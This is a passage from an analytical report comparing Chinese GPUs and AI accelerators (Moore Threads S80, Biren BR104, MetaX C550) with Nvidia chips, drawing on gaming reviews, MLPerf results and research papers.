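| Assetto Corsa | 11 | 3.5 | 318.9 | 0.2 | 152 |
| Counter-Strike: GO | 9 | 92.5 | 211.5 | 6.4 | 101 |
| Payday 2 | 9 | 72.6 | 104.3 | 5.0 | 50 |

The S80's result in Assetto Corsa is so low that it must reflect a fault specific to that game rather than the card's general speed. Across the other five games, the GTX 1050 Ti was about 2.5 times as fast by geometric mean, which stops one game from dominating the average. Since the GTX 1050 Ti has only about a seventh of the S80's peak TFLOPS, it delivered roughly 17 times as many frames per TFLOPS. In the worst of EXPreview's Unigine Valley results, the RTX 3060 delivered about nine times as many frames per TFLOPS as the S80.

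### ComputerBase, March 2024

The German site ComputerBase imported an S80 and tried it in eleven games, only four of which started. In those four, at 1080p, the S80 averaged 42 fps and Nvidia's GTX 1650 averaged 117. ComputerBase writer Philipp Ernicke republished the results in *Nach dem S80-Debakel* in November 2026, when Moore Threads was advertising a successor.

ComputerBase also tested processors with integrated graphics, a small GPU on the same chip as the main processor. AMD's Ryzen 7 8700G averaged 80 fps, 90% more than the S80, and the cheaper Ryzen 5 8600G averaged 67 fps. The S80 narrowly beat the older Ryzen 7 5700G, which averaged 39 fps.

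The S80's test system had a Ryzen 7 5800X and DDR4 memory, while the GTX 1650's had an Intel Core i5-12500 and faster DDR5. This difference may have lowered the S80's frame rate by a few frames per second, but it could hardly explain a gap of almost three to one.

Averaging only the games that started also overstates the S80's gaming performance, because it leaves out the seven that did not start.

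### Driver faults and hardware limits

Several kinds of evidence point to the driver as the main cause of these results. Synthetic tests, which exercise one part of the chip at a time, often went better than games and showed that parts of the hardware worked. In 3DMark06's single-texturing test, which measures how fast a card can apply textures to surfaces, EXPreview's S80 processed 134.8 billion texture samples per second, compared with 59.9 billion for the RTX 3060. With several textures at once, the two cards were nearly level, at 168.5 and 177.3 billion. The S80 also moved data to and from the PC faster, helped by its newer PCIe 5.0 connection.

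Even so, the S80's best score was only 37% of its theoretical rate. Its 256 texture units run at 1.8 GHz, enough for about 461 billion samples per second. The RTX 3060 has 112 units at a similar clock speed and reached about 89% of its theoretical rate.

Changing the resolution also helps find the bottleneck. A 4K picture has four times as many pixels as a 1080p one, so a GPU that spends most of its time colouring pixels should slow down sharply at 4K. In League of Legends, EXPreview's S80 dropped only from 149 to 128 fps, which means each frame took 6.7 milliseconds at 1080p and 7.8 at 4K. If the time for pixel work is proportional to the number of pixels, it took up only about 0.4 milliseconds of the 1080p frame. The rest went to work that does not depend on resolution, such as processing geometry and preparing commands on the main processor. HotHardware ruled out a slow processor as the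 cause, and the game's own code is also unlikely to be the cause because BullsLab's GT 1030 ran the game at 260 fps, so the driver is the best remaining explanation.

BullsLab's footage is consistent with this, showing the S80 at only about 50% utilization during play, according to TweakTown's *Chinese Moore Threads MTT S80 GPU destroyed by the 30W NVIDIA GeForce*. When EXPreview ran the Final Fantasy XIV benchmark, the card rendered textures incorrectly under DirectX 11 but correctly under DirectX 9.

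ComputerBase also tested the smaller S30, which has a quarter of the S80's arithmetic units. It averaged 11 fps, about a quarter of the S80's 42. If the main processor had been holding both cards back, they would have run at similar speeds, so most of the time in those games probably went to work on the GPU itself. The cause could be weak hardware or inefficient machine code from the driver's shader compiler, which makes a chip do more work to produce the same image.

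Some reviewers did not rule out hardware as a cause of the S80's poor gaming performance. In *Moore Threads MTT S80 GPU Escapes China, Gets Benchmarked*, a discussion of PC Watch's results, Tom's Hardware's staff argued that good hardware makes drivers easier to write and that a driver can only partly work around faulty hardware. BullsLab concluded from old Moore Threads presentations that the S80 uses a PowerVR design from the British company Imagination Technologies. PowerVR chips are best known from phones, and scaling such a design up to a 255-watt desktop card may have caused problems.

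### Power draw

BullsLab reported that the S80 averaged 252 watts in games, compared with 30 for the GT 1030 and 120 for the GTX 1060. The Nvidia figures match the cards' official ratings, so BullsLab may not have measured them. PC Watch reported a much lower average of 142 watts for the S80, and 60 for the GTX 1050 Ti. By PC Watch's figures, the GTX 1050 Ti delivered about six times as many frames per watt as the S80 in the five games where the S80 worked normally.

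The S80 also drew a lot of power at idle. EXPreview measured 114.6 watts in 2022, and ComputerBase measured about 100 watts in 2024, with the fan running constantly. In October 2024, an owner of the card tested it for Geeks3D, the site behind the FurMark stress test. Geeks3D's *Moore Threads MTT S80 Graphics Card Tested (3DMark, FurMark)* (2024) reported an idle draw of 116 watts, probably because the card's clock never dropped below 1,800 MHz. A driver normally slows the clock when there is little to do.

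If PC Watch's card idled at a similar level, playing a game added less than 30 watts. Such a small increase for a card rated at 255 watts would suggest that most of its arithmetic units were unused even during a game. BullsLab's measurement of 252 watts does not fit this explanation. Differences in games, drivers or measuring methods could have contributed to the disagreement.

### Driver updates and retests

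Early in 2024 the Chinese outlet EJ Hardware tested driver version 240.90 and found that it roughly doubled the S80's speed in 3DMark Fire Strike and in games including League of Legends, CrossFire and Dota 2, as TechPowerUp reported. Speed in Genshin Impact changed little. Because the card's hardware was the same, the gains show that the older driver had left some of its speed unused.

ComputerBase's March 2024 results were less encouraging. Driver updates had by then raised the Fire Strike score by 140%, but most games had gained much less. The exception was Dota 2, a popular game in China that Moore Threads had tuned the driver for. The S80 still lost to the Ryzen 7 8700G in that game, according to TweakTown's *AMD's Ryzen 8000G with integrated Radeon graphics outperforms China's Moore Threads*. The 42 fps average therefore already includes the largest improvement anyone had reported by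 then.

In February 2025 Moore Threads released driver version 290.100 and claimed gains of 40% in Infinity Nikki, 50% in Death Stranding and over 120% in A Plague Tale. T0@st's *Moore Threads Claims 120% Gaming Performance Improvement for MTT S Series GPUs* attributes these figures to the company's internal tests. Tom's Hardware's *China's fastest gaming GPUs get 20% performance boost in GTA V* reports that Moore Threads claimed gains from another update of 20% in Grand Theft Auto V and about 10% in Lost Ark, Valorant and Assetto Corsa. These percentages mean little without the starting frame rates. A 10% gain on the 3.5 fps that PC Watch measured in Assetto Corsa would be too small to notice, so Moore Threads had presumably fixed that game's performance earlier.

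Geeks3D provides the clearest independent check, because the same owner tested the same card with three drivers. In FurMark at 1080p, the S80 ran at 25 fps with version 270.80, 37 with 270.90 and 65 with 290.100. The score rose 73% with the last update, though the owner described it as a 100% boost. The card became 2.6 times as fast within months, so the oldest driver had been delivering less than 40% of what the hardware could do. However, FurMark is far easier to optimise for than a game, because it draws one furry object over and over.

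Воробьев retested the S80 and S70 in games with the September 2026 driver and found almost no change in a year. DirectX 12 still did not work properly, and the list of supported Western games was nearly the same. The Polish site PurePC gave its verdict as "I expected little and got even less" (translated from Polish) in the subtitle of *Test chińskiej karty graficznej Moore Threads MTT S80* (2026).

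User-submitted PassMark results are similarly uneven. By July 2026, ten S80 results averaged 101 fps in the DirectX 9 test, 4 in DirectX 10, 24 in DirectX 11 and 16 in DirectX 12, according to Videocard Benchmarks' *Moore Threads MTT S80 vs GeForce RTX 5080*. Each test draws a different scene, so the four averages are not directly comparable, but 4 fps is too slow to use.

The updates have closed a good part of the gap to the RTX 3060 in simple tests and a few tuned games, but most of the gap probably remains in games generally. If every game in ComputerBase's average had gained 50% since March 2024, the S80 would average 63 fps, still slower than the Ryzen 5 8600G's integrated graphics. Even if every game had gained 120%, the best of the company's February 2025 claims, the S80 would average 92 fps, compared with the GTX 1650's 117. The RTX 3060, whose peak is below the S80's, is much faster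 still.

The reviews also help in judging the speedups Moore Threads advertises for its next gaming chip, Lushan. Multiplying the S80's 42 fps by the promised factor of 15 would give 630 fps, an extrapolation Ernicke calls obviously unsuitable. ComputerBase has no ray tracing baseline because its S80 could not start DirectX 12 games.

The problem does not seem to be limited to Moore Threads. Lisuan, a Chinese company outside the five, rates its LX 7G100 gaming card at 24.6 TFLOPS. TweakTown's *China's Lisuan LX 7G100 packs 24.6 TFLOPS* (2026) reports tests in which the card was 23% faster than the GTX 1060, which has a peak of about 4.4 TFLOPS, and only a third as fast as Nvidia's current RTX 5060. The GTX 1060 therefore delivered between four and five times as much gaming performance per TFLOPS as the LX 7G100, a smaller shortfall than the S80's.

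### From games to AI work

The S80's 17-fold shortfall is a poor guide to the performance of AI chips. A game gives the driver thousands of different shaders and a constantly changing mix of small jobs. Most of a language model's arithmetic is multiplying large matrices, and the model repeats the same few operations for every token. Engineers can tune a small set of routines for this by hand, and the program doesn't need DirectX. PassMark's results are consistent with this explanation, since the S80 does better relative to Nvidia's RTX 5080 in the general computing test than in 3D graphics.

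Games also leave much of an AI chip untested. They make little or no use of the S80's 128 matrix units, and they don't test the links between cards or whether a cluster can run for weeks without failing. The company's current AI card, the S5000, also uses a newer chip design.

Moore Threads made Dota 2 much faster by tuning for that one game, while games that received less attention improved far less. A vendor can do the same for a popular AI model such as Llama, and a benchmark that uses that model will then overstate the chip's speed on untuned models. AI developers who write their own unusual operations face much the same problem as S80 owners whose games Moore Threads has not yet worked on.

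## Biren's MLPerf entry and China's own benchmark suites

Gaming reviewers could buy an S80, but the five companies sell their data-centre chips mainly to businesses, and few outsiders get to test one. A benchmark with published rules can partly substitute for independent testing, because others can check how the vendor ran it. The best-known benchmark for AI hardware is MLPerf, which the industry group MLCommons manages. Biren entered its BR104 chip in the September 2022 round, MLPerf Inference v2.1, which also included Nvidia's A100 and H100.

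### How MLPerf works

MLPerf has separate suites for training and inference. A training score is the time a system takes to train a given model to a set quality. MLCommons' *MLPerf Training* lists the targets. For example, the image classifier ResNet-50 had to label 75.9% of its test pictures correctly. A chip that gains speed by calculating with too little precision may take longer to reach the target, or never reach it. Training times also vary by chance, so submitters repeat each run, discard the fastest and slowest, and average the rest. The result is still uncertain by roughly 2.5% for image models and 5% for others.

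An inference test uses an already trained model. MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference* describes a standard program, called a load generator, that sends requests to the system in a fixed pattern. In the offline scenario, all the data arrives at once, and the system can group it to keep the chip as busy as possible. In the server scenario, requests arrive in bursts and the system has to answer within a time limit, so scores are lower.

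The answers must also be nearly as accurate as those the model gives in FP32. For BERT, a language model that finds the answer to a question in a passage of text, submitters can aim for 99% or 99.9% of the FP32 accuracy. The stricter target used to require FP16, according to NVIDIA, but the H100 met it in the faster FP8 format.

MLPerf has a closed division, where everyone runs the same model, and an open division, where submitters may change or retrain it. Only closed results can support a comparison between chips, because the changes allowed in the open division can greatly improve a result. In June 2026 the server maker HPE cut its training time for the large language model Llama 3.1 405B from 475 minutes to 50 on a single rack of Nvidia chips by changing the training settings in the open division, according to MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0*. In Biren's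 round, the startup Moffett reported 95,784 images per second on ResNet-50 for its S30 accelerator, more than the H100's 81,292. But Moffett competed in the open division with a sparse version of the model, which skips most of the multiplications. The closed division bans this, as an Nvidia director explained in Russell (2022), *Nvidia, Qualcomm Shine in MLPerf Inference*.

MLCommons also sorts entries by availability. Customers can already buy or rent every part of an "available" system. A "preview" system must qualify as available by the next round, and a third category covers experimental and internal hardware. The H100 was a preview entry in September 2022, so Biren was competing with a chip that customers could not yet get.

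Submitters run the tests themselves and publish their code, and other submitters can examine the entries before the results come out. This review can catch a wrong model or a missed accuracy target. MLCommons sometimes corrects or invalidates a result after publication and records the change in a public log.

### The BR104 against the A100 and H100

Biren's main system held eight BR104 cards, each rated at 300 watts, in an Inspur NF5468M6 server. It ran Biren's own BIRENSUPA software and competed in the closed division. Biren submitted results for two of the round's six models, ResNet-50 and BERT at the 99.9% target.

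Biren reported offline totals of more than 424,600 images per second on ResNet-50 and more than 22,100 samples per second on BERT, in the statement that Russell reprinted. The per-card figures below are those totals divided by eight. The Nvidia figures are for single GPUs in the offline scenario and come from the company's press release in Mujtaba, *NVIDIA Clean Sweeps MLPerf AI Benchmarks With Hopper H100 GPU*.

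| Model | BR104, per card | A100 | H100 | BR104 ÷ A100 | BR104 ÷ H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (images/s) | 53,100 | 41,893 | 81,292 | 1.27 | 0.65 |
| BERT (samples/s) | 2,760 | 1,757 | 7,921 | 1.57 | 0.35 |

Mujtaba does not give the accuracy target for Nvidia's BERT figures, but it was almost certainly 99.9%. In the same round, Alibaba reported 107,060 queries per second from 32 A100s at the 99% target, or about 3,350 per GPU. Nvidia's figure of 1,757 is about half that, as expected if the stricter target forced the A100 to use FP16 instead of INT8.

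The comparison is slightly unfair to Biren because cards in a full server share a main processor and may slow each other down, whereas Nvidia's figures are for one GPU alone. Lenovo's *Marching on with MLPerf, Breaking Some Records While Attempting New Ones* offers a closer match. Eight A100s on plug-in PCIe cards, the same type as Biren's, processed 318,162 images per second in a Lenovo server. This is consistent with the "more than three-hundred thousand" that Lenovo cited for the September 2022 round. Against that system, Biren's advantage on ResNet-50 is 33% rather than 27%.

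The BR104 was the only chip besides the H100 to beat the A100, as Gwennap noted in *Hopper, Startups Debut MLPerf Scores*. Without the H100, Nvidia would have lost first place on both models to Biren, then a three-year-old company.

### How much of the paper advantage survived

Lecture slides by the AI educator ZOMI give the BR104's peak as 1,024 TOPS in INT8 and 512 TFLOPS in BF16. The A100's dense peaks are 624 and 312, so the BR104 is 1.64 times as fast on paper in either format. Dividing the measured ratio by the paper ratio gives the share of the advantage that survived:

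- ResNet-50: 1.27 ÷ 1.64 = 77%, or 81% against Lenovo's eight-card system
- BERT: 1.57 ÷ 1.64 = 96%

A result of 100% would mean that the BR104 used its peak performance as efficiently as the A100 did, and on BERT it came close. The S80 did far worse in the gaming reviews. In PC Watch's tests, it delivered about a seventeenth of an old Nvidia card's frame rate per TFLOPS, whereas the BR104 lost at most a quarter of its advertised advantage. The two chips come from different companies, but the contrast supports the view that a startup can tune its software for a few matrix-heavy models long before it can support thousands of games.

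The BERT figure assumes that Biren used a 16-bit format. This is probably right, because according to NVIDIA it is hard to reach the 99.9% accuracy target in INT8 without retraining the model, and the closed division does not allow retraining. If Biren did use INT8 while the A100 needed FP16, the paper ratio would be 1,024 ÷ 312, or 3.3, and the measured advantage would be only 48% of that.

The H100's INT8 peak is about 1,980 TOPS, so by the same calculation the BR104 should have reached 52% of the H100's speed on ResNet-50, but it reached 65%. The H100 did worse relative to its peak than the BR104, most likely because the newer Nvidia chip's software was still immature. Gwennap reported that the H100's scores fell short of Nvidia's own expectations. According to Nvidia's press release, software had made the A100 up to six times as fast since its first MLPerf round in 2020, so the H100 also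 had room to improve.

On BERT, the H100 was almost three times as fast as the BR104, chiefly because it used FP8. ZOMI's slides list no FP8 mode for Biren's chips, which had to do the same work in a longer format. The BR104's measured speed was 35% of the H100's, although its 16-bit peak is 52% of the H100's (512 versus 989 TFLOPS).

Energy efficiency is harder to judge. Gwennap compared the chips' rated power and concluded that the BR104 uses less than either Nvidia chip. Biren's card processed about 1.7 times as many images per rated watt as the 400-watt A100. But Nvidia also sells the A100 as a 300-watt PCIe card. If Lenovo used that version, Biren's advantage per watt is 33%, the same as its advantage in speed.

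The results also allow a rough check on Biren's launch claims. Huanqiu reported that the company put the BR104 at 1.4 to 1.6 times the performance of the leading foreign chip then on sale, evidently the A100. The BERT result is within that range, but the ResNet-50 result is below it. For the larger BR100, Tom's Hardware calculated in *Nvidia H100 'Hopper' Benchmark Results Published* that a chip twice as fast as the BR104 would beat the H100 at image classification. Such a chip would process about 106,000 images per second, but on BERT it would still lose to the H100, with 5,500 samples per second to 7,900.

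### Why the result does not carry over to today's Biren cards

ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters and BERT about 340 million. In a 16-bit format, BERT takes up less than one gigabyte, so each card can hold its own copy and work independently. The largest Llama 3.1 model would need about 810 gigabytes and has to be split across many cards. Biren's scores therefore don't measure the performance of the links between its cards, which matters a great deal for large models. BERT also processes text without generating any, so its workload resembles prefill and the test measures little of a card's decode performance.

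Biren also chose which tests to enter, and it skipped the four covering object detection, speech recognition, medical imaging and product recommendation. KRAI, a British firm that helps chip companies prepare their entries, wrote in its statement for the round that nearly every MLPerf inference test poses its own challenges. A startup with few engineers might pick the two most familiar models to save time, or the two that best suit its chip. Either way, the 77% and 96% figures are more likely to be near the top of the BR104's range than in the middle.

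Inspur provided a partial second check by entering the same server model with four BR104 cards. It described the performance as "very good", but its statement did not include a figure. Inspur was also trying out the chip as a potential customer, and it presumably relied on Biren's software. Results from many partners are more persuasive. In the June 2026 training round, ten of AMD's partners submitted results on AMD chips, and AMD reported that their scores on two Llama models were within 6% of its own.

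The biggest limitation is that the BR104 had little time to become a product. In October 2022, a month after the results came out, the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to Chinese customers and of the means to make such chips for them, which disrupted Biren's production. The rules covered chips that exceeded limits on both peak arithmetic performance and total input and output, the latter set at 600 gigabytes per second. According to ZOMI, the BR100's links to other cards carry 512 gigabytes per second and its PCIe connection another 128, for a total of 640, so Biren had a strong reason to change its designs.

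Biren went on to sell chips under different names, the BR106, BR110 and BR166. They may share much of the BR104's design, but a change in clock speed, memory or links would alter their performance. The 2022 scores are therefore evidence of what Biren's engineers could achieve, but multiplying them by the number of current Biren cards would not give a reliable estimate of those cards' total performance.

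### Absence from later rounds

None of the five companies is among the 23 submitters that AIwire (2025) lists for Inference v5.0, the April 2025 round. MLCommons announced a record 24 organisations and five newly available processors for the next major revision, v6.0, in April 2026 (Kanter, 2026, *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0*). The accelerators came from AMD, Nvidia and Intel (Kim, *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*).

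Training v6.0 followed in June 2026, with 95 results from 24 organisations, according to 快科技's *MLPerf 6.0训练榜单公布* (2026). MLCommons' collection of submitters' statements covers all 24. None is from the five companies, and the only accelerators identified are from Nvidia or AMD. A short news report on the September 2026 inference round, HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026), mentions only AMD, Nvidia and Intel. In November, Nvidia had the fastest result on every test in Training v6.1, as Koparkar (2026) reported in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, but this does not rule out slower entries from others.

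The cost of taking part can't be the whole explanation, because entries range from thousands of chips to a single server. The cloud company CoreWeave used 8,192 Nvidia GPUs to bring DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese MoE model, to the target quality in 2.02 minutes. TTA, a South Korean testing body, trained the small Llama 3.1 8B on eight Nvidia cards, and the small software company tiny corp did so on one machine with AMD chips. Moore Threads could enter eight S5000s in the same test. The result would largely settle whether the card delivers over 74% of a leading foreign chip's training performance, as the company claims.

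The best-documented reason for staying away from MLPerf comes from KRAI, which wrote in 2022 that hardware startups are "understandably wary" of spending scarce engineering time on benchmarks instead of their customers' work. KRAI was writing about startups in general, not these five companies, and it had an interest in overcoming their reluctance because it sells help with MLPerf entries.

Other explanations are guesses. The five companies sell mostly in China, where a good MLPerf score may win few orders. Publishing the code for an entry would show rivals some of their software. They may also want to avoid attention from American export regulators, or they may expect to lose badly. Nvidia and AMD now train in 4-bit formats in MLPerf, while the S5000's shortest format is FP8, so it would be at a disadvantage even with perfect software.

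The last guess is plausible, but a chip's absence from MLPerf is weak evidence for it. Google's chips are among the most widely used alternatives to Nvidia's, yet Kim reported that Google did not enter its latest AI chip in Inference v6.0 and entered none of its own AI chips in the round before that. AMD submitted nothing for the DeepSeek-R1 model in April 2026. By September a cluster of 512 AMD chips led that test, according to HardverFokusz.hu.

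The gap in participation also makes Biren's old scores harder to compare with recent ones. HardverFokusz.hu reported that Nvidia's software alone had raised its performance by up to 1.6 times in the five months between v6.0 and v6.1. AIwire reported that the best Llama 2 70B score in April 2025 was 3.3 times that of a year earlier, partly because of newer chips. A fair comparison needs results from the same round, and for Biren that round is from 2022.

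### FlagPerf and CAICT

China has its own benchmark programmes. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research institute, leads FlagPerf, an open-source project it built with chip vendors. The code includes tests for both Nvidia's GPUs and Chinese chips such as Iluvatar's, so FlagPerf can in principle be used to compare them directly.

FlagPerf is part of FlagOS, a set of software tools that lets developers write an AI model once and run it on many makes of chip. According to the FlagOS overview, FlagPerf is meant to measure hardware in combination with a model, a framework (the library in which developers write the model) and a compiler. One chip can therefore have several valid scores, depending on the software. An MLPerf submitter, by contrast, normally enters the fastest combination it can find.

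That difference could make FlagPerf more useful to a buyer. FlagOS has a shared library of mathematical routines and a compiler that supports several makes of chip. A test with these tools would be closer to the speed a customer gets without help from the vendor's engineers, while a test with the vendor's own software would be closer to the chip's best. The overview gives no scores for any chip, but if a hypothetical card reached 40% of its peak with the shared tools and 60% with the vendor's, the gap would show how much the customer depends on the vendor.

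BAAI does not sell chips, but it has an interest in the results because FlagOS is more valuable if Chinese chips run well on it. Vendors also helped build the tests. A FlagPerf result deserves more weight when BAAI runs the test on its own machines. If a vendor adapts the code and supplies the numbers, the result is no more independent than an MLPerf entry.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, tests AI hardware and software. The ministry wants China's chip industry to succeed, which gives CAICT an indirect stake in the outcome. The form of a CAICT result matters even more, because a certificate confirming that a card can run a certain model is evidence only of compatibility, and a very slow card could earn one. To estimate capacity, an analyst needs the measured throughput,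 the number format, the software version and the score of a named Nvidia chip on the same task.

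## Laboratory tests that ran the same model on several chips

Researchers who develop training methods sometimes run one model on several chips and publish the speeds. Two papers from 2025 are especially detailed. The first compares MetaX's C550, a data-centre card with 64 GB of memory, with Nvidia's A800 and A100. The second compares four chips, identified only by letter, and the chip with the highest peak performance ranked third in measured speed.

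### Training on MetaX's C550

*SpikingBrain* (Pan, Feng et al., 2025) describes two language models trained on hundreds of C550s. Most of the team works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. The researchers built the smaller model, which has about 7 billion parameters, from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B by replacing its attention mechanism with two that need less computation. Half the layers use sliding-window attention, which relates each token only to the last 4,000 or so. The other half use linear attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size and updates it with every token.

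The change makes the model a harder test of MetaX's software than an ordinary Qwen or Llama model, because few models use linear attention and chip vendors have had less reason to tune their software for it.

In training, each C550 processed 1,558 tokens per second, at an MFU of 23.4%. Nvidia A800s with the same parallel layout reached 25.8%. The A800 is a version of the A100 that Nvidia made for China, with the same peak arithmetic speed but slower links between cards.

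A parallel layout divides the work among chips, and this one combined two methods. In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds a few of the model's layers and passes its results to the next chip. In data parallelism, several copies of the model train on different texts and then combine their corrections. Pan and colleagues used four pipeline stages and eight copies, which comes to 32 cards if they listed every setting. They used 256 cards to train on texts of 128,000 tokens, and the MFU there may have been different, since larger clusters usually spend more time on communication.

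The same layout may not suit both chips equally well. The A800 has 80 GB of memory, a quarter more than the C550, and might have run faster with a layout that used the extra memory. On the other hand, the C550's performance suffered because compatibility problems forced the team to use older versions of two important software packages.

### Recovering the C550's peak

Pan and colleagues do not state the peak they used to calculate the C550's MFU, but it follows from their other figures. At six operations per parameter per token, each card did 6 × 7 billion parameters × 1,558 tokens per second, or about 65 trillion useful operations per second (65 TFLOPS). If that is 23.4% of the peak, the peak is about 280 TFLOPS.

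The result depends on the parameter count. Qwen2.5-7B has about 7.6 billion parameters, which gives a peak of about 304 TFLOPS. The peak would be higher if the researchers also counted the arithmetic inside the attention mechanism, and lower if they left out some parameters. A peak near 300 is easier to reconcile with 240 TFLOPS than with 128, the two conflicting peaks for MetaX's older C500.

The paper omits the A800's speed, but the same method puts it at about 80 useful TFLOPS, or 25.8% of the chip's 312 TFLOPS peak.

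| Parameters assumed | C550, useful TFLOPS | C550, implied peak | A800, implied tokens/s | C550 speed ÷ A800 speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 billion | 65 | 280 | 1,917 | 0.81 |
| 7.6 billion | 71 | 304 | 1,765 | 0.88 |

Pan and colleagues call the two MFU results comparable, and the C550's is only 9% lower than the A800's. But the C550's peak performance is also lower, so its speed was 12 to 19% below the A800's.

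The A800 result is rather low, near the bottom of the 25 to 35% range that the Lenovo researchers assume for this generation of Nvidia chips. At 35%, an A800 would reach 109 useful TFLOPS, and the C550's 65 to 71 would be 60 to 65% of that. The unusual model may explain the low figure, in which case the comparison is fair. But if the team spent less effort tuning the A800, the comparison overstates the C550's relative performance.

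### The forward pass on its own

Pan and colleagues also timed the forward pass of the same model on a C550 and an 80 GB A100. They fed in one text at a time, used identical settings on both chips, and averaged several passes after a warm-up. The last column below is the C550's throughput divided by the A100's.

| Text length (tokens) | A100 (tokens/s) | C550 (tokens/s) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
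| 1,024 | 11,141 | 8,266 | 0.74 |
| 2,048 | 12,317 | 10,440 | 0.85 |
| 4,096 | 12,524 | 10,898 | 0.87 |
| 8,192 | 12,622 | 11,392 | 0.90 |
| 16,384 | 12,769 | 11,847 | 0.93 |

The paper reports a ratio of 0.769 for the shortest text, but dividing its throughputs gives 0.742. Either the ratio or one of the throughputs is a misprint.

Converting these speeds into times helps explain why the C550 does better on long texts. The A100 took 92 milliseconds for 1,024 tokens and 1,283 for 16,384, while the C550 took 124 and 1,383. The extra 15,360 tokens took the A100 1,191 milliseconds and the C550 1,259, only 6% more. Extrapolating to zero tokens gives a fixed overhead of about 12 milliseconds per pass on the A100 and 40 on the C550. This overhead is probably the time the software needs to start the many operations in a pass, which hardly depends on the length of the text.

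A customer switching from the A100 to the C550 would therefore lose about a quarter of the speed on short prompts processed one at a time, but less than a tenth on long documents. Grouping short prompts should also reduce the loss, since the whole group shares the fixed overhead.

Both chips came much closer to their peaks in this test than the same two designs did in training, where they reached only about a quarter. If each token takes two operations per parameter, the A100 ran at about 179 TFLOPS on the longest text, or 57% of its peak, and the C550 ran at 166 TFLOPS, or 59% of a peak of 280. Training adds a backward pass, communication between cards and often some recomputation, and this extra work substantially lowered utilization on both Nvidia's and MetaX's chips.

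The C550's relative speed was also somewhat lower in training (0.81 to 0.88) than in the forward pass on texts of 8,192 tokens or more. Its older software and the links between cards may have contributed, but the results do not separate their effects.

### Where the C550 is faster and where it is slower

Pan and colleagues also timed individual operations in a block of the model's layers. They always processed 65,536 tokens in total but divided them into texts of different lengths. The table gives the C550's time relative to the A100's, so a minus sign means the C550 was faster.

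| Texts × length | Whole block | Feed-forward | Linear attention | Sliding-window attention | Normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 4,096 | +1.9% | −6.2% | +54.6% | −4.2% | −2.9% |
| 8 × 8,192 | +0.6% | −6.0% | +45.8% | −6.0% | −2.9% |
| 4 × 16,384 | −0.7% | −5.8% | +33.7% | −5.1% | −2.7% |
| 2 × 32,768 | −0.3% | −5.7% | +33.6% | −3.2% | −2.7% |
| 1 × 65,536 | −0.5% | −6.1% | +23.9% | +4.2% | −2.9% |

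On the C550, the feed-forward layers, which are mostly large matrix multiplications, took about 6% less time, while linear attention took 24 to 55% more. These differences nearly cancel out because linear attention accounts for only about an eighth of the block's time, judging by its small effect on the total.

The split fits how the team adapted the model. They switched basic operations to MetaX's own tuned libraries, but wrote the linear attention in Triton, a programming language for GPU routines that works on several makes of chip. On MetaX's platform they had to use an older version of Triton, which limited them to smaller blocks of data and a narrower search for good settings. They acknowledge that this reduced performance.

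On this evidence, an ordinary model without linear attention might run about as fast on a C550 as on an A100, at least on one card with plenty of text to process. A newly invented kind of layer would probably perform closer to the linear attention result at first. Better software could narrow that gap without changing the chip.

The feed-forward result is surprising because the C550's implied peak of 280 to 304 TFLOPS is lower than the A100's. To finish 6% sooner, the C550 would have to use a 9 to 19% larger share of its peak than the A100 did. Well-tuned libraries could achieve that, but the C550's true peak may also be higher than the MFU figure implies.

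The absolute times in this test are harder to interpret. At the speeds in the forward-pass test, an A100 should process 65,536 tokens through the entire model in about 5.1 seconds, yet the paper gives 7.1 to 7.3 seconds for the block alone. The timings must include repeated passes or other extra work. The percentages are still usable if that work was the same on both chips.

### MetaX's part in the tests

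Two of the paper's authors, Jian Yang and Guoliang Sun, work for MetaX. According to the paper's list of contributions, they helped discuss and analyse the results, while other authors adapted the software and trained the models. MetaX also supplied much of the training software, including features for recovering from failures and for sharing the work of an MoE model more evenly. The acknowledgements list public research grants and a Shanghai technology company as sources of support, but not MetaX.

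A partner ran these tests with the vendor's help, so an independent laboratory might measure lower performance on the same cards. The results are still more informative than a data sheet because the paper names the Nvidia chips, gives the settings and reports an operation that ran up to 55% slower on MetaX's hardware, which marketing material would probably have omitted.

The paper's claims about reliability are less balanced. Pan and colleagues call the cluster's stability exceptional because a training session ran for more than two weeks without interruption. They also mention deadlocks and cards running out of memory when they split long texts across several servers. They fixed these problems by making the cards wait for one another after each exchange of data. The paper gives no failure count or comparable record for the A800s.

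The paper reports a speedup of more than 100 times on an input of 4 million tokens. The researchers measured their model on 128 Nvidia H100s, not MetaX chips, and compared it with an extrapolation for the original Qwen model. The speedup comes from an attention mechanism that needs less computation.

### Four unnamed chips

*H2* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes software that trains one model on several kinds of chip at once. As a baseline, the team at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory first trained a model with 100 billion parameters on each of four kinds of chip separately, using 256 chips each time. The model has the same general design as Llama and uses all its parameters for every token.

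The paper calls the chips A, B, C and D and gives each one's FP16 peak only as a range relative to the A100's. Tang and colleagues evidently used the A100's dense peak of 312 TFLOPS as the baseline. They mention in passing that Chip A has a peak of 182 TFLOPS, which is 58% of 312 and within the range they give, but only 29% of the A100's sparse peak.

The last two columns below follow from the measured speeds, by the same calculation as for the C550.

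| Chip | Peak ÷ A100 peak | Memory (GB) | TGS | Useful TFLOPS | Implied MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 to 1.0 | 96 | 136.9 | 82 | 26–53% |
| B | 0.5 to 1.0 | 64 | 143.7 | 86 | 28–55% |
| C | below 0.5 | 32 | 46.2 | 28 | at least 18% |
| D | 1.5 to 2.0 | 32 | 99.5 | 60 | 10–13% |

Chip D has the highest peak performance of the four chips, at least one and a half times Chip B's, but it was only the third fastest at training the model. Chip B trained the model 44% faster than Chip D.

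Some of the ranges can be narrowed. Chip A's MFU is 45% with a peak of 182 TFLOPS. The paper also mentions a "Chip C" with 512 TFLOPS and 32 GB, but its own table puts Chip C's peak below 156 TFLOPS. The description fits Chip D, so "C" is probably a mistake for "D", and Chip D's MFU would then be about 12%.

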